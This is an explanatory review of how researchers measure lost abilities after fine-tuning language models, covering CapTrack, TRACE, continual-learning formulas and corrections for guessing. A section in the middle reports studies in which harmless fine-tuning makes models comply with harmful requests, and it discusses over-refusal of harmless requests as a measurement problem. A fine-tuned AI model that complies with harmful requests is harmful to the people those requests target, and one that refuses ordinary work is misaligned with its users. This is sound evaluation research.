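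GSM8K illustrates the division because it appears in all three groups. For CAN, the model passes if it solves the word problem. For WILL, it passes if it attempts the problem, since a model shouldn't refuse harmless arithmetic. For HOW, the model is told to answer in JSON, a data format that other programs can read, and it passes if its output is valid JSON with the required fields. A fine-tuned model could pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

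Thede and colleagues built the suite from existing benchmarks because new ones would be expensive and soon out of date. They shortened the large ones, cutting MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) from 12,000 questions to 1,000, and altered others to test something new. For instance, they had a Llama model reword questions without changing their meaning, to see whether a fine-tuned model still answered them correctly.

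Fixed rules produce 38 of the 52 measures. For the other 14, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, makes one small judgment at a time, such as whether a source supports a single claim, and a program adds up the judgments. When Thede and colleagues repeated the scoring with other judge models, the measured changes typically varied by about 1.1 percentage points.

The measures have different units, so CapTrack expresses each change relative to the starting model:

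relative deviation = 100% × (score after − score before) / score before

Thede and colleagues sort the results into five bands.

| Band | Relative deviation | New score if the old one was 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | above −1% | above 79.2% |
| Minor | −1% to −5% | 76% to 79.2% |
| Moderate | −5% to −10% | 72% to 76% |
| Major | −10% to −20% | 64% to 72% |
| Catastrophic | below −20% | below 64% |

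Dividing by the starting score exaggerates losses on tests where the model was weak to begin with. If it started at 20%, a drop of just over 4 pp would count as catastrophic. The bar exam model lost 10.9 pp on WildJailbreak and 19.4 pp on MATH, but the WildJailbreak loss is larger relative to the starting score, at about 50% compared with 27%. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that a model with higher starting scores looks more stable than a weaker one that lost the same number of points. The bands also use the same limits for accuracy and answer length, although losing 20% of correct answers would usually matter more than a 20% cut in length. Reporting the scores before and after fine-tuning alongside the band avoids both problems.

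### Legal and medical training on seven models

Thede and colleagues applied the suite to seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families that could already follow instructions and had 4 billion to 80 billion weights. They trained each on legal or medical data with two methods, SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO). SFT used 60,000 examples, half from the chosen field. DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It used 126,000 pairs, 40% from the chosen field.

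The results for the largest Qwen model show why CapTrack uses so many measures. After legal training, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by 0.4% and its IFEval score by 0.7%, so a developer who checked only knowledge and instruction following would have seen no damage. But its multilingual robustness, which CapTrack measures with word problems and reading questions in languages such as German, Thai and Arabic, fell by 16.4%. Its answers also became 4.3% less wordy. Someone who used the model only in English might never notice the multilingual loss, but a firm with clients in several countries would.

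SFT caused much more forgetting than DPO. The two methods had used different data and training settings, so Thede and colleagues compared them again with the same number of examples, share of field-specific data, learning rate and batch size. The average relative deviation was −12.66% with SFT and −2.71% with DPO.

They suggest that DPO does less damage because its loss, unlike that of SFT, refers back to the starting model:

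loss = −log σ( β [ log(P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x)) − log(P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to the prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, P is the model in training and P₀ is a fixed copy of the starting model. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. At the start P equals P₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. The bracket grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. When β times the bracket reaches 3, the loss is only about 0.05, and further changes to the weights can reduce it only slightly.

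The models trained with DPO could also have forgotten less because they learned less. For the legal data, the target scores are mostly evidence against this. DPO did better than SFT on five of the seven models on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The medical results are less clear. SFT improved all seven models on a test of cause and effect in biomedical texts, while DPO made two of them considerably worse.

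The families differed as much as the methods. These are the relative deviations after SFT on legal data, averaged over the models in each family:

| Measure | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Coverage of the expected information | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

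Llama's multilingual robustness fell by 29.4%, but Gemma's hardly changed. Long texts caused few problems in any model family. Larger models did not consistently forget less than smaller ones, except in citing the right sources. Replacing the legal data with general instructions from the Tülu 3 collection helped some abilities and harmed others, so the narrow subject of the training data does not seem to be the main cause of forgetting.

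### When a change of style is a loss

The largest falls in that table are in length and formatting, where a fall least clearly means that the model has become worse. CapTrack's formatting measure counts bullet points, tables and emojis, for example, and many lawyers would prefer fewer emojis. Thede and colleagues accept that brief and uniform answers may suit some fields, and they let the people deploying a model judge whether a change is harmful.

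The coverage score helps with that judgment by splitting a reference answer into separate claims and counting how many of them the model's answer includes. Llama's answers became 35.8% shorter and covered 14.1% less of the expected information, so they lost some content that a reader would probably have wanted. If coverage had stayed level, the shorter answers would just have been more concise.

It also matters whether users can get the old style back by asking. If a model gives short answers by default but still writes a full explanation on request, its default style has changed, and a line in the prompt can correct that. If it stays brief when someone asks for detail, it has become worse at following instructions, which any developer should count as a loss. A developer who chose short training answers on purpose should treat brevity as part of the target task and leave it out of the retention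 score.

A rise in a score can be just as ambiguous. When Thede and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, Llama's coverage went from 14.1% below the starting model to 4.8% above it. They caution that a recovered score may reflect padding or rigid response patterns, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

One of CapTrack's measures of willingness is harder to interpret. It tracks how often a model attempts a response instead of refusing when the question is missing from its prompt. Thede and colleagues removed the question by cutting the last 100 tokens from long prompts that ended in one. After SFT, the measure fell by 54.9% in the Gemma models. Refusing is unhelpful when the model could ask what the user wants, but it is better than inventing a question and answering it. A fall on this measure is therefore a reason to read the replies before calling the model worse.

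### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Refusing harmful requests is another default behavior that fine-tuning can remove, and its loss can hurt people who never used the model. The developer may not know about the loss, because even harmless training data can cause it.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on either Alpaca or Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions with answers. GPT-4 then judged the models' replies to harmful requests. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After training on Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% for Llama. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally led to more harmful replies.

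Later work has found the same effect in newer models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on versions of the same two collections without any safety-related questions. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests and counted how many the models fulfilled. The share rose substantially with both models and both collections. It also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, in the most extreme case from 73% to 82% across five runs.

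Fraser and colleagues also replaced the human-written training answers with answers written by the Llama model itself. Training on these did far less damage, which suggests that new content or an unfamiliar format in the answers causes most of the harm. Unlike the open models, GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after training. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to its fine-tuning service, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning itself.

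Fine-tuning on a very small amount of harmless data can make a model comply with harmful requests. The models in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) had received extra safety training and complied with none of the harmful requests in a test called HEx-PHI. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples from Alpaca undid much of that training's effect. Choosing the 100 examples that conflicted least with the safety training reduced the damage, but the models still complied with more than 52% of the requests.

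Losses were much smaller in experiments by Joshi and colleagues, who chose training settings with retention in mind. Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildGuardTest fell from 77.2% to 75.1% after SFT on chemistry questions, and to 65.2% after the bar exam training. These figures come from a different test and cannot be compared directly with the 52%, but they show that harmless fine-tuning does not always destroy refusal.

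Scores on the target task don't show whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's safety. *SPQR* (2025), a benchmark that scores safety, prompt-following and visual quality, found that prompt-following and quality often held steady or improved after harmless fine-tuning while harmful behavior returned.

Testing refusal alone creates a different problem. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on any safety benchmark. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers 98 of 100 harmless ones, but refuses all 200 after fine-tuning. A suite with only the harmful requests would show a gain of 10 percentage points even though the model had become useless. A suite with only the harmless requests would give full marks to a model that answered everything, including harmful requests.

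CapTrack separately measures whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether it refuses harmless ones. Its harmless requests are the GSM8K problems, which are an easy test because few models would refuse to do arithmetic. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, would be a stricter test.

Compliance is also a crude measure of harm. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a fine-tuned model was asked for insults to use against a relative and replied with a vague sentence about the economy. The automatic grader counted the request as fulfilled. A model can also give fewer harmful answers because training has made it worse at answering anything. Qi and colleagues suspected this when further passes through the training data did not raise the share of harmful replies. Ordinary ability tests in the same suite help tell such a model from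 a safe one.

### What an average can hide

Once a suite covers nine abilities, it is tempting to report their average. Suppose a model keeps eight of them exactly as they were, and its refusal score falls from 90% to 45%. The change in the average is

(8 × 0 − 45) / 9 = −5 pp

A reader who sees only the average cannot tell this model from one that lost 5 pp in every category. Most developers could accept the uniform loss, but few would release an assistant that had stopped refusing half of what it used to refuse. By the same arithmetic, a developer who allows an average loss of 2 pp also allows a loss of 18 pp in a single category.

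Gains in some abilities can also hide losses in others when the scores are averaged. After the chemistry training, the Qwen model's score for following instructions fell by 9.0 pp, but its programming score rose by 5.8 pp, and the nine-part average fell by only 1.4 pp. The programming gain doesn't help a user whose instructions the model now fails to follow.

Thede and colleagues compared a single average over all their benchmarks with the averages for separate groups of abilities. Some models whose overall average barely changed scored much lower on robustness, default behavior or consistency over several turns. The difference between the overall and group figures was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Group averages can also hide losses in single abilities, such as multilingual robustness, which is only one part of CAN. Developers can report every ability and the largest single fall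 without extra testing because they already have the scores.

### Whether a few tests can stand in for many

Running a wide suite on every trial takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found that some abilities could stand in for others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions many times with different learning rates and batch sizes, using both SFT and a form of self-distillation. In most pairs of categories, the losses were strongly correlated, so settings that hurt one ability tended to hurt the other.

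They then tried all 84 sets of three categories from the nine. For each set, they looked for the training settings with the best combined result on the target task and the three categories. For 23 sets, these settings matched those chosen with the full suite for both training methods. They took one of the 23, made up of MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, and used only that set to choose settings for the bar exam and for a task on calling software tools. The settings matched those chosen with the full suite every time. Eleven of the other 22 sets would also have matched every time.

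CapTrack's results seem to contradict this. Thede and colleagues correlated the changes in their measures across models, fields and training methods. The correlation was weaker than 0.3 in 67% of the pairs, and the median strength was 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that the measures overlap little and that a wide suite is worth having.

Both findings can be true because the two studies varied different things. As a rough model, suppose that

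loss in an ability = strength of the training × vulnerability of that ability

Joshi and colleagues calculated their correlations within one model and one target task, so the vulnerabilities stayed roughly the same while the strength of the training changed. Suppose a model loses 2 percentage points in mathematics and 1 in refusal for each unit of strength. Runs at strengths of 1, 2 and 3 units would then lose 2, 4 and 6 points in mathematics and 1, 2 and 3 points in refusal. The two losses are perfectly correlated, so either one is enough to rank the runs.

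Thede and colleagues kept the training settings fixed for each method and changed the model. Suppose four models under the same training lost 2 and 2, 2 and 6, 6 and 2, and 6 and 6 pp in mathematics and refusal, respectively. The correlation would then be zero, so a model's loss in mathematics would not help predict its loss in refusal. The real results resemble this, with Llama losing much of its multilingual ability and Gemma almost none. CapTrack also measures length and formatting, and there is less reason to expect these to change with accuracy than to expect two accuracy scores to change together.

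A small suite can therefore be good enough for choosing between settings but still measure the chosen model's losses poorly. In the self-distillation run on the bar exam, for example, using three categories led to the same settings as using all nine, but the average loss was 2.9 pp across the three and 5.4 pp across the nine. Most of the difference came from instruction following, which was not among the three and fell by 23 pp.

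## Formulas for forgetting and transfer

After a single round of fine-tuning, each test has two scores, one from before and one from after. A model fine-tuned over several rounds has a score on every task after every round, so researchers have to choose which scores to compare. The usual formulas come from research on continual learning. Papers in this field often use the same name for different calculations, so their figures can look comparable when they are not.

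### The accuracy matrix

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) arranges the scores in a matrix, as do many later papers. The model trains on T tasks in order. After each one, it is tested on all T tasks, including those it has not trained on yet. R(i, j) is its accuracy on task j after training on task i.

Suppose a network learns three tasks in turn. Each task consists of questions with five options, so an untrained network scores about 20%.

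| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After training on task 1 | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| After training on task 2 | 70% | 85% | 25% |
| After training on task 3 | 60% | 75% | 90% |

The diagonal (80, 85, 90) holds the score on each task just after the network trained on it. Scores below the diagonal belong to earlier tasks, and scores above it to tasks still to come. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate three measures from such a matrix:

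average accuracy = 1/T × Σ R(T, i), for i = 1 to T

backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], for i = 1 to T − 1

forward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], for i = 2 to T

Here b(i) is the accuracy of the untrained network on task i. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, (60 + 75 + 90)/3 = 75%. Backward transfer is the average change from the diagonal to the last row. The network lost 20 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, so backward transfer is −15 pp. Forward transfer is the average gain over the untrained score just before training on each task begins. The network was 10 points above the untrained score on task 2 and 5 points above it on task 3, so forward transfer is +7.5 pp.

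### More training and more forgetting

One of their experiments used 20 tasks, each with 1,000 images of handwritten digits rotated by a fixed angle. They varied the number of passes through each task's data and compared several methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. Their own method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), stores some examples of each earlier task. If a weight update would raise the loss on any task's stored examples, GEM replaces it with the closest update that would not. The table gives average accuracy and backward transfer.

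| Method | One pass | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training of one network | 53%, −8 pp | 49%, −25 pp | 43%, −40 pp |
| A separate small network per task | 56%, 0 pp | 64%, 0 pp | 67%, 0 pp |
| EWC | 55%, −19 pp | 59%, −17 pp | 61%, −11 pp |
| GEM | 86%, +5 pp | 88%, +2 pp | 89%, −2 pp |

More passes made the plain network forget far more. They also made it learn each task better at first, which we can work out because the formulas imply that

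mean of the diagonal = average accuracy − (T − 1)/T × backward transfer

In the three-task example this gives 75 + 2/3 × 15 = 85, the mean of 80, 85 and 90. For the plain network, the mean score just after training on each task was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. A developer who tested only at that point would have chosen five passes, which left the network with the lowest average accuracy at the end. The network had enough capacity for all 20 tasks, since it reached 89% when their examples were shuffled together.

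Longer training does not always increase forgetting, however. With EWC, backward transfer improved from −19 to −11 pp as the number of passes rose.

Backward transfer alone is also a poor basis for choosing a method. The separate networks scored zero, meaning they forgot nothing, because later training never touched them, but after one pass their average accuracy was 30 points below GEM's. Forward transfer, in contrast, can favor a method that forgets more. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), experiments on LIBERO, a benchmark of task sequences for robots, show that plain sequential fine-tuning can beat methods designed for continual learning on forward transfer while retaining less.

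### The best past score and the failure to learn

Backward transfer uses only two scores for each task, so it ignores whatever happened between them. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, give the example of a model whose accuracy on task 1 is 70%, 80%, 60% and 50% after the first, second, third and fourth tasks. Backward transfer counts a loss of 20 points, from 70% to 50%. But the second task had raised the score to 80%, so they count a loss of 30 points. Their measure of forgetting for task j, after training on task k, is

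forgetting = (highest of R(1, j), …, R(k − 1, j)) − R(k, j)

They average this over all earlier tasks. In the three-task example, performance on each earlier task peaked right after the model was trained on it, so forgetting is backward transfer with the sign reversed, or 15 percentage points.

Using the best past score tends to overstate forgetting, because test scores vary a little by chance and the highest of several is likely to be a lucky one. Even if a model's true accuracy never changed, this measure would tend to show some forgetting, and more of it in longer sequences.

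Scores from the middle of a sequence can also show forgetting that later training partly reverses. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) describes models that learned five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. Some of them did much worse on general tests after learning to count, then partly recovered while learning the next skill. Comparing only the first and last scores would have understated the loss for anyone using the intermediate model.

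Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with a second measure, intransigence, which is the inability to learn a new task:

intransigence for task k = A(k) − R(k, k)

A(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. If the reference model scored 92% on task 3 of our example, intransigence would be 2 pp. A method that barely lets the weights change will have low forgetting and high intransigence. Forgetting corresponds to retention in ordinary fine-tuning, and intransigence corresponds to target performance, except that intransigence compares the model with a reference model and not with its own earlier score.

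They also point out that the matrix depends on how much help the model gets during the test. Suppose five tasks each teach a network to tell two digits apart, starting with 0 and 1 and ending with 8 and 9. If the network is told which task an image comes from, it chooses between two digits. Otherwise it must choose among all ten, which is much harder. Forgetting scores from the two kinds of test are not comparable.

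### One name for several calculations

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, 2020) defines forward transfer as the average improvement on a new task over a model trained only on that task. Suppose a separate model for each task in our example would reach 88%. The network reached 85% on task 2 and 90% on task 3, so its forward transfer is (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 pp.

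*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) defines forward transfer as the plain mean of all the scores above the diagonal, which gives (30 + 20 + 25)/3 = 25%. The same network therefore has a forward transfer of +7.5, −0.5 or 25, depending on which paper's formula is used.

The first two results differ because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure what a model can do on a task before training on it, while Pan and colleagues measure how well it does afterwards. Earlier tasks gave our network a small head start on later ones but made its results after training slightly worse on average.

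The figure of 25 is harder to interpret because it has no baseline. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the untrained score so that the result could not be negative. They wanted all their measures on a scale from 0 to 1 so that they could combine them into one score. Without the baseline, a network with no forward transfer would score 20 in our example. In their own experiment, all five methods had a forward transfer of 0.10 on tasks with ten classes each, which is what guessing would give.

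Others have still adopted their version. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines it with the forgetting measure based on the best past score. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses another definition, how fast a model learns the final task compared with learning it from scratch.

Backward transfer has several versions too. These are the results for our example:

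| Calculation called backward transfer | Result |
|---|---|
| Last row minus diagonal, averaged over the two earlier tasks | −15 |
| The same total divided by all three tasks | −10 |
| Changes since training, averaged over every later test of every earlier task | −13.3 |
| The same, with a negative result replaced by zero | 0 |
| Mean of the scores below the diagonal, with nothing subtracted | 68.3 |

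Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the version that gives −15. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, a benchmark for language models, divide by the number of all tasks, which makes forgetting look smaller. The formula of Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues gives −13.3 because it includes the model's results after each task, not only at the end. Mai and colleagues report only the positive part and count losses in their forgetting measure. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, use the last version. They give EWC a backward transfer of 76.5% on photographs from successive years, but that number is an accuracy, not an improvement.

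The sign of backward transfer also reverses when lower scores are better, as with a loss or an error rate. If our example recorded errors instead of correct answers, the error rate would rise from 20% to 40% on task 1 and from 15% to 25% on task 2. The same formula would give +15, so a positive number would mean forgetting. Atmuri, Kumar and Bhogarajula (2026), in *The Art of Not Forgetting*, measure the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of a text. They warn that positive backward transfer means forgetting on this scale, and admit that they got the sign wrong partway through the project.

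Papers also differ in the order of the two indices. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts the task first and the training stage second. If the rows and columns of our matrix were swapped, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula would give a backward transfer of −60 instead of −15.

Readers comparing two papers therefore need to check what each formula subtracts and divides by, and whether a higher or lower score is better. They also need to check the order of the tasks, which can change the score. Atmuri and colleagues trained their model on 15 kinds of text, and its backward transfer ranged from +0.24 to +0.44 bits per byte depending on the order. Publishing the whole matrix for each order would avoid most of these problems, because readers could calculate whichever measure they needed.

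### Abilities outside the sequence

Each column of the matrix represents a task that the model trains on. That is enough for a network that starts from random weights, because it has no other abilities to lose. But a pretrained language model can already translate, write programs and follow instructions, and the matrix has no columns for these abilities unless the training sequence includes them.

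A related problem is that the forward transfer formula uses an untrained network as its baseline, which can hide harm done by training on earlier tasks. A pretrained model usually does better than an untrained network on a new task even before fine-tuning, so its forward transfer can be positive even when the earlier training lowered its score. Suppose the model in our example had started at 35% on tasks 2 and 3. Its scores just before training on them were 30% and 25%, so forward transfer would be −7.5 pp against its own starting scores, instead of +7.5 pp.

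TRACE addressed the missing abilities by adding a retention suite to the matrix. It trains a model on eight datasets in turn, with 5,000 training examples each. The tasks are to

- answer school science questions
- classify statements about US monetary policy
- summarize city council meetings
- identify opinions in Chinese social media posts
- simplify German news
- complete Python code
- solve two kinds of arithmetic problem

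The general ability delta is the average change on M other tests since before the first task:

general ability delta = 1/M × Σ [G(t, i) − G(0, i)], for i = 1 to M

G(0, i) is the starting model's score on general test i, and G(t, i) is the score after training on t tasks. The instruction-following delta and the safety delta use the same formula with different tests.

Wang and colleagues tested five chat models that are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The six general tests included MMLU and GSM8K. The results for two sizes of Llama 2 show why the matrix was not enough. In the replay runs, the model also trained on 10% of the earlier data and on some general instructions.

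| Model and training | Average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer | General ability delta | GSM8K before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full fine-tuning | 48.7 | −8.3 | −2.6 | 26.1, 3.5 |
| 7B, LoRA | 12.7 | −45.7 | −7.0 | 26.1, 14.7 |
| 7B, replay | 55.5 | +2.6 | −2.3 | 26.1, 3.0 |
| 13B, full fine-tuning | 49.9 | −7.0 | −13.3 | 43.1, 2.1 |
| 13B, LoRA | 28.0 | −36.5 | −7.8 | 43.1, 24.7 |
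| 13B, replay | 56.6 | +0.4 | −9.3 | 43.1, 3.0 |

With replay, both models had positive backward transfer, so by that measure they forgot nothing. Yet they could no longer solve more than about 3% of the GSM8K word problems. Replay protected the tasks whose examples it repeated, which did not include school arithmetic with worked solutions. For the 13B model, LoRA had the worst results in the sequence and would rank last on the matrix alone, but it preserved general ability best.

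The general ability delta for the fully fine-tuned 7B model was only −2.6 percentage points, because gains of 9.8 points on multilingual questions and 7.3 points on yes-or-no reading questions partly offset a loss of 22.6 points on GSM8K.

Wang and colleagues think the form of the training answers explains much of the damage to reasoning. The answers in the two arithmetic datasets were numbers without any working. Reasoning scores rose after the model trained on the science questions, whose answers include explanations, and fell after the other tasks. This suggests that the models may partly have learned to answer without showing any working.

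For instruction following and safety, they had GPT-4 compare the answers of each trained model with those of its starting model, instead of reporting the deltas they had defined. All three ways of training made the models worse at following instructions, LoRA most of all. On safety, GPT-4 judged most pairs of answers a tie. The safety test had only 178 prompts, all about hateful speech, so the ties are weak evidence about other harmful requests.

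The paper also reports some numbers inconsistently. The 13B model's starting score on GSM8K is 28.8% in the abstract but 43.1% in the results table, though its arithmetic collapses almost completely from either score. The fully fine-tuned 7B model's backward transfer is −8.3% in one table and 8.3% in another, so a reader who saw only the second table could mistake forgetting for improvement.

### Sequence benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

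TRACE remains in use. *CoDe-LoRA*, published in October 2026, evaluates a new method on it, with average performance and backward transfer as the two main measures. Chen and colleagues ran TRACE on newer models, which still forgot a great deal under plain sequential SFT. Backward transfer was −13.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, −10.9 for Qwen3-8B and −17.1 for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original −8.3, so they don't show that newer models forget more. Chen and colleagues used different training settings and divide by seven where TRACE's formula divides by eight. Dividing by seven would turn −8.3 into about −9.5.

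Their results show how backward transfer can favor a method that learns less. They compared SDFT, a form of self-distillation, with their own method. After each task, their method has the model answer some questions from earlier tasks and adds its most confident answers to the next round of training. The results on Qwen2.5-7B were as follows.

| Method | Backward transfer | Average accuracy | Mean score just after training |
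|---|---|---|---|
| SDFT | −1.0 | 61.2 | 62.1 |
| Replay of the model's own answers | −2.1 | 65.1 | 66.9 |

The last column follows from the other two by the formula for the diagonal. SDFT lost about one point less per task, but its average score just after training on each task was nearly five points lower. The whole gap in average accuracy comes from the meeting summaries, where the model ended at 27.8 with SDFT and 63.6 with the other method. SDFT probably never taught the model to write them well. If the model had learned to and then forgotten, it would have needed large gains on other earlier tasks to keep backward transfer near −1.

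Newer benchmarks cover more fields and kinds of data. *MedCL-Bench* (2026) presents ten biomedical text datasets in eight random orders, so its results depend less on any one order. Guo, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-CTBench*, train models that accept images as well as text on seven tasks, in one order and its reverse. Besides final answers, they score the model's written reasoning for logic, use of the image and knowledge of the subject. Reasoning quality often fell less than answer accuracy.

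The opposite can also happen. *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning* (2026) describes cases where a model's answers stay mostly correct but it comes to rely on different evidence, such as the wording of a question about a chart instead of the chart itself. An accuracy matrix would show almost no change, although the model might fail when a chart doesn't match what the question's wording suggests.

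Few methods have protected general abilities well in such sequences. *LLaVA-c* (2025) trained an image-and-text model on five datasets in turn and found that earlier continual-learning methods reduced forgetting of those datasets, but general performance still fell considerably. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* tracks eight general benchmarks throughout its sequence of five skills, much as TRACE does for text. This design shows losses in both the trained skills and general abilities, and the stage at which each loss happened.

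*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI system gets better at later problems by discovering a pattern they share with earlier ones, instead of using a fixed list of skills to train. This is closer to learning on the job than to fine-tuning, and it measures improvement through experience more than the loss of old abilities.

### Absolute and relative losses

All the formulas above subtract one score from another, but some papers also divide. The choice can change which ability seems to have declined most. Training the 7B Llama model on TRACE with LoRA lowered its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and on GSM8K.

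| Test | Before | After | Absolute change | Relative change | Share of starting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.6% | 53.4% | −17.1 pp | −24% | 76% |
| GSM8K | 26.1% | 14.7% | −11.4 pp | −44% | 56% |

Reading lost more percentage points, but arithmetic had the larger relative drop because the model lost almost half of a much smaller starting score. The final score as a share of the starting score equals 100% plus the relative change, so the two measures always give the same ranking.

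Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many users a loss will affect. Out of 100 questions of each kind, the model would get about 17 more wrong in reading and 11 more in arithmetic. The relative change is better for judging how much of an ability is left, but it exaggerates losses when the starting score is low, as CapTrack's relative deviations do. Neither scale corrects for guessing, which matters for BoolQ because a model can get about half of its yes-or-no questions right by chance.

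There are also two ways to average the relative change. The mean of the two relative changes is −34%. If we average the scores first and then calculate the relative change, we get −29%, because BoolQ's higher starting score gives it more weight. A paper that reports an average relative loss has to specify which of these it calculated.

Shares also depend on the score in the denominator. *LLaVA-c* reports that, with its own method, the model's score on a general test is 97% of its score before training on any of the five datasets. Guo and colleagues divide the final score on each task by the score just after training on that task. In the three-task example, the final score of 60% on task 1 is 75% of the score just after training on that task, but three times the untrained score.

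## Counting individual answers, guesses and noise

The formulas above all compare average scores, so a gain on one question cancels a loss on another. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right both before and after fine-tuning. The average hasn't changed, but the individual answers may have:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 740 | 60 (lost) |
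| Wrong before | 60 (gained) | 140 |

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one fact, such as the name of a US president, doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they count lost and gained answers separately. In this example, each comes to 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. (They call the gains backward transfer, a term the previous section used for a change in average scores.) *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also counts lost answers, but as a share of those that were right to begin with, which gives 60 out of 800, or 7.5%.

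The two averages give only the difference between gains and losses, not the size of either. If the model scores 80% both before and after fine-tuning, it could have lost anywhere from 0 to 200 answers.

### The correction for guessing

Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses. To allow for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. A random pick is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so a model with accuracy a has a share of lucky answers equal to

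x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

In the example, 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones, so the model really knew about 733 answers.

An answer is lost by chance if the model guessed right before training and was wrong afterwards. Harmon and colleagues multiply the shares for these two events, with a₀ as the accuracy before training and a₁ as the accuracy after it:

chance loss = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

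chance gain = (1 − a₀) × (1 − a₁)/(k − 1)

They subtract these from the raw loss and gain, and replace any negative result with zero. In the example, the chance loss is 0.067 × 0.2, or 1.3%, so the corrected loss is 4.7%. The corrected gain is also 4.7%.

They also calculate ceilings. A model can't forget more than it knew, so the highest possible loss is

a₀ − x₀ = (k × a₀ − 1) / (k − 1)

The ceiling on losses is 73.3% in the example. The ceiling on gains uses the same formula with a₁, because a model can't have gained more than it knows after training. At a starting score of 30%, the ceiling on losses is only 6.7%, so a corrected loss of 5% would mean the model had lost most of what it knew.

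### Why the correction removes too little

To test the formula, suppose a model has forgotten nothing. It still answers the same 733 questions correctly without guessing, and it guesses again on the other 267. The chance of guessing right the first time and wrong the second is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16, so it loses about 50 correct answers and gains about 50 others. Raw forgetting is therefore 5%. The correction should remove all of it, but it removes only 1.3 percentage points and leaves 3.7%.

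The error is in the second factor. The formula assumes that the model will get 20% of its earlier lucky guesses wrong, because it gets 20% of the whole test wrong. But all of those guesses were on questions it couldn't answer, and there a new guess is wrong 75% of the time. For a model that guesses afresh and has forgotten nothing, the right amount to subtract is

(1 − a) / k

The two formulas give the same result only when a model guesses every answer at random, as in an example from Harmon and colleagues where two random guessers on two-option questions produce a loss of 25%. The mismatch grows with accuracy. At 90% accuracy on four-option questions, their formula subtracts 0.3%, while fresh guessing produces a loss of 2.5%.

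However, a model may pick the same option every time it doesn't know the answer. Its guesses then cause no losses, and any correction for guessing is too large. So the 60 lost answers in the example could be only 10 more than fresh guessing would produce, or they could all result from training.

The paper's example of the correction contains a separate mistake. Harmon and colleagues write that if accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, raw forgetting is 10% and corrected forgetting is about 6%. But their formula gives a chance loss of 0.067 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves corrected forgetting of 8%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) kept both the formula and the 6% figure in the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The example also assumes that the model gained no correct answers. If it had gained any, raw forgetting would have to be more than 10%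 for accuracy to fall by 10 points.

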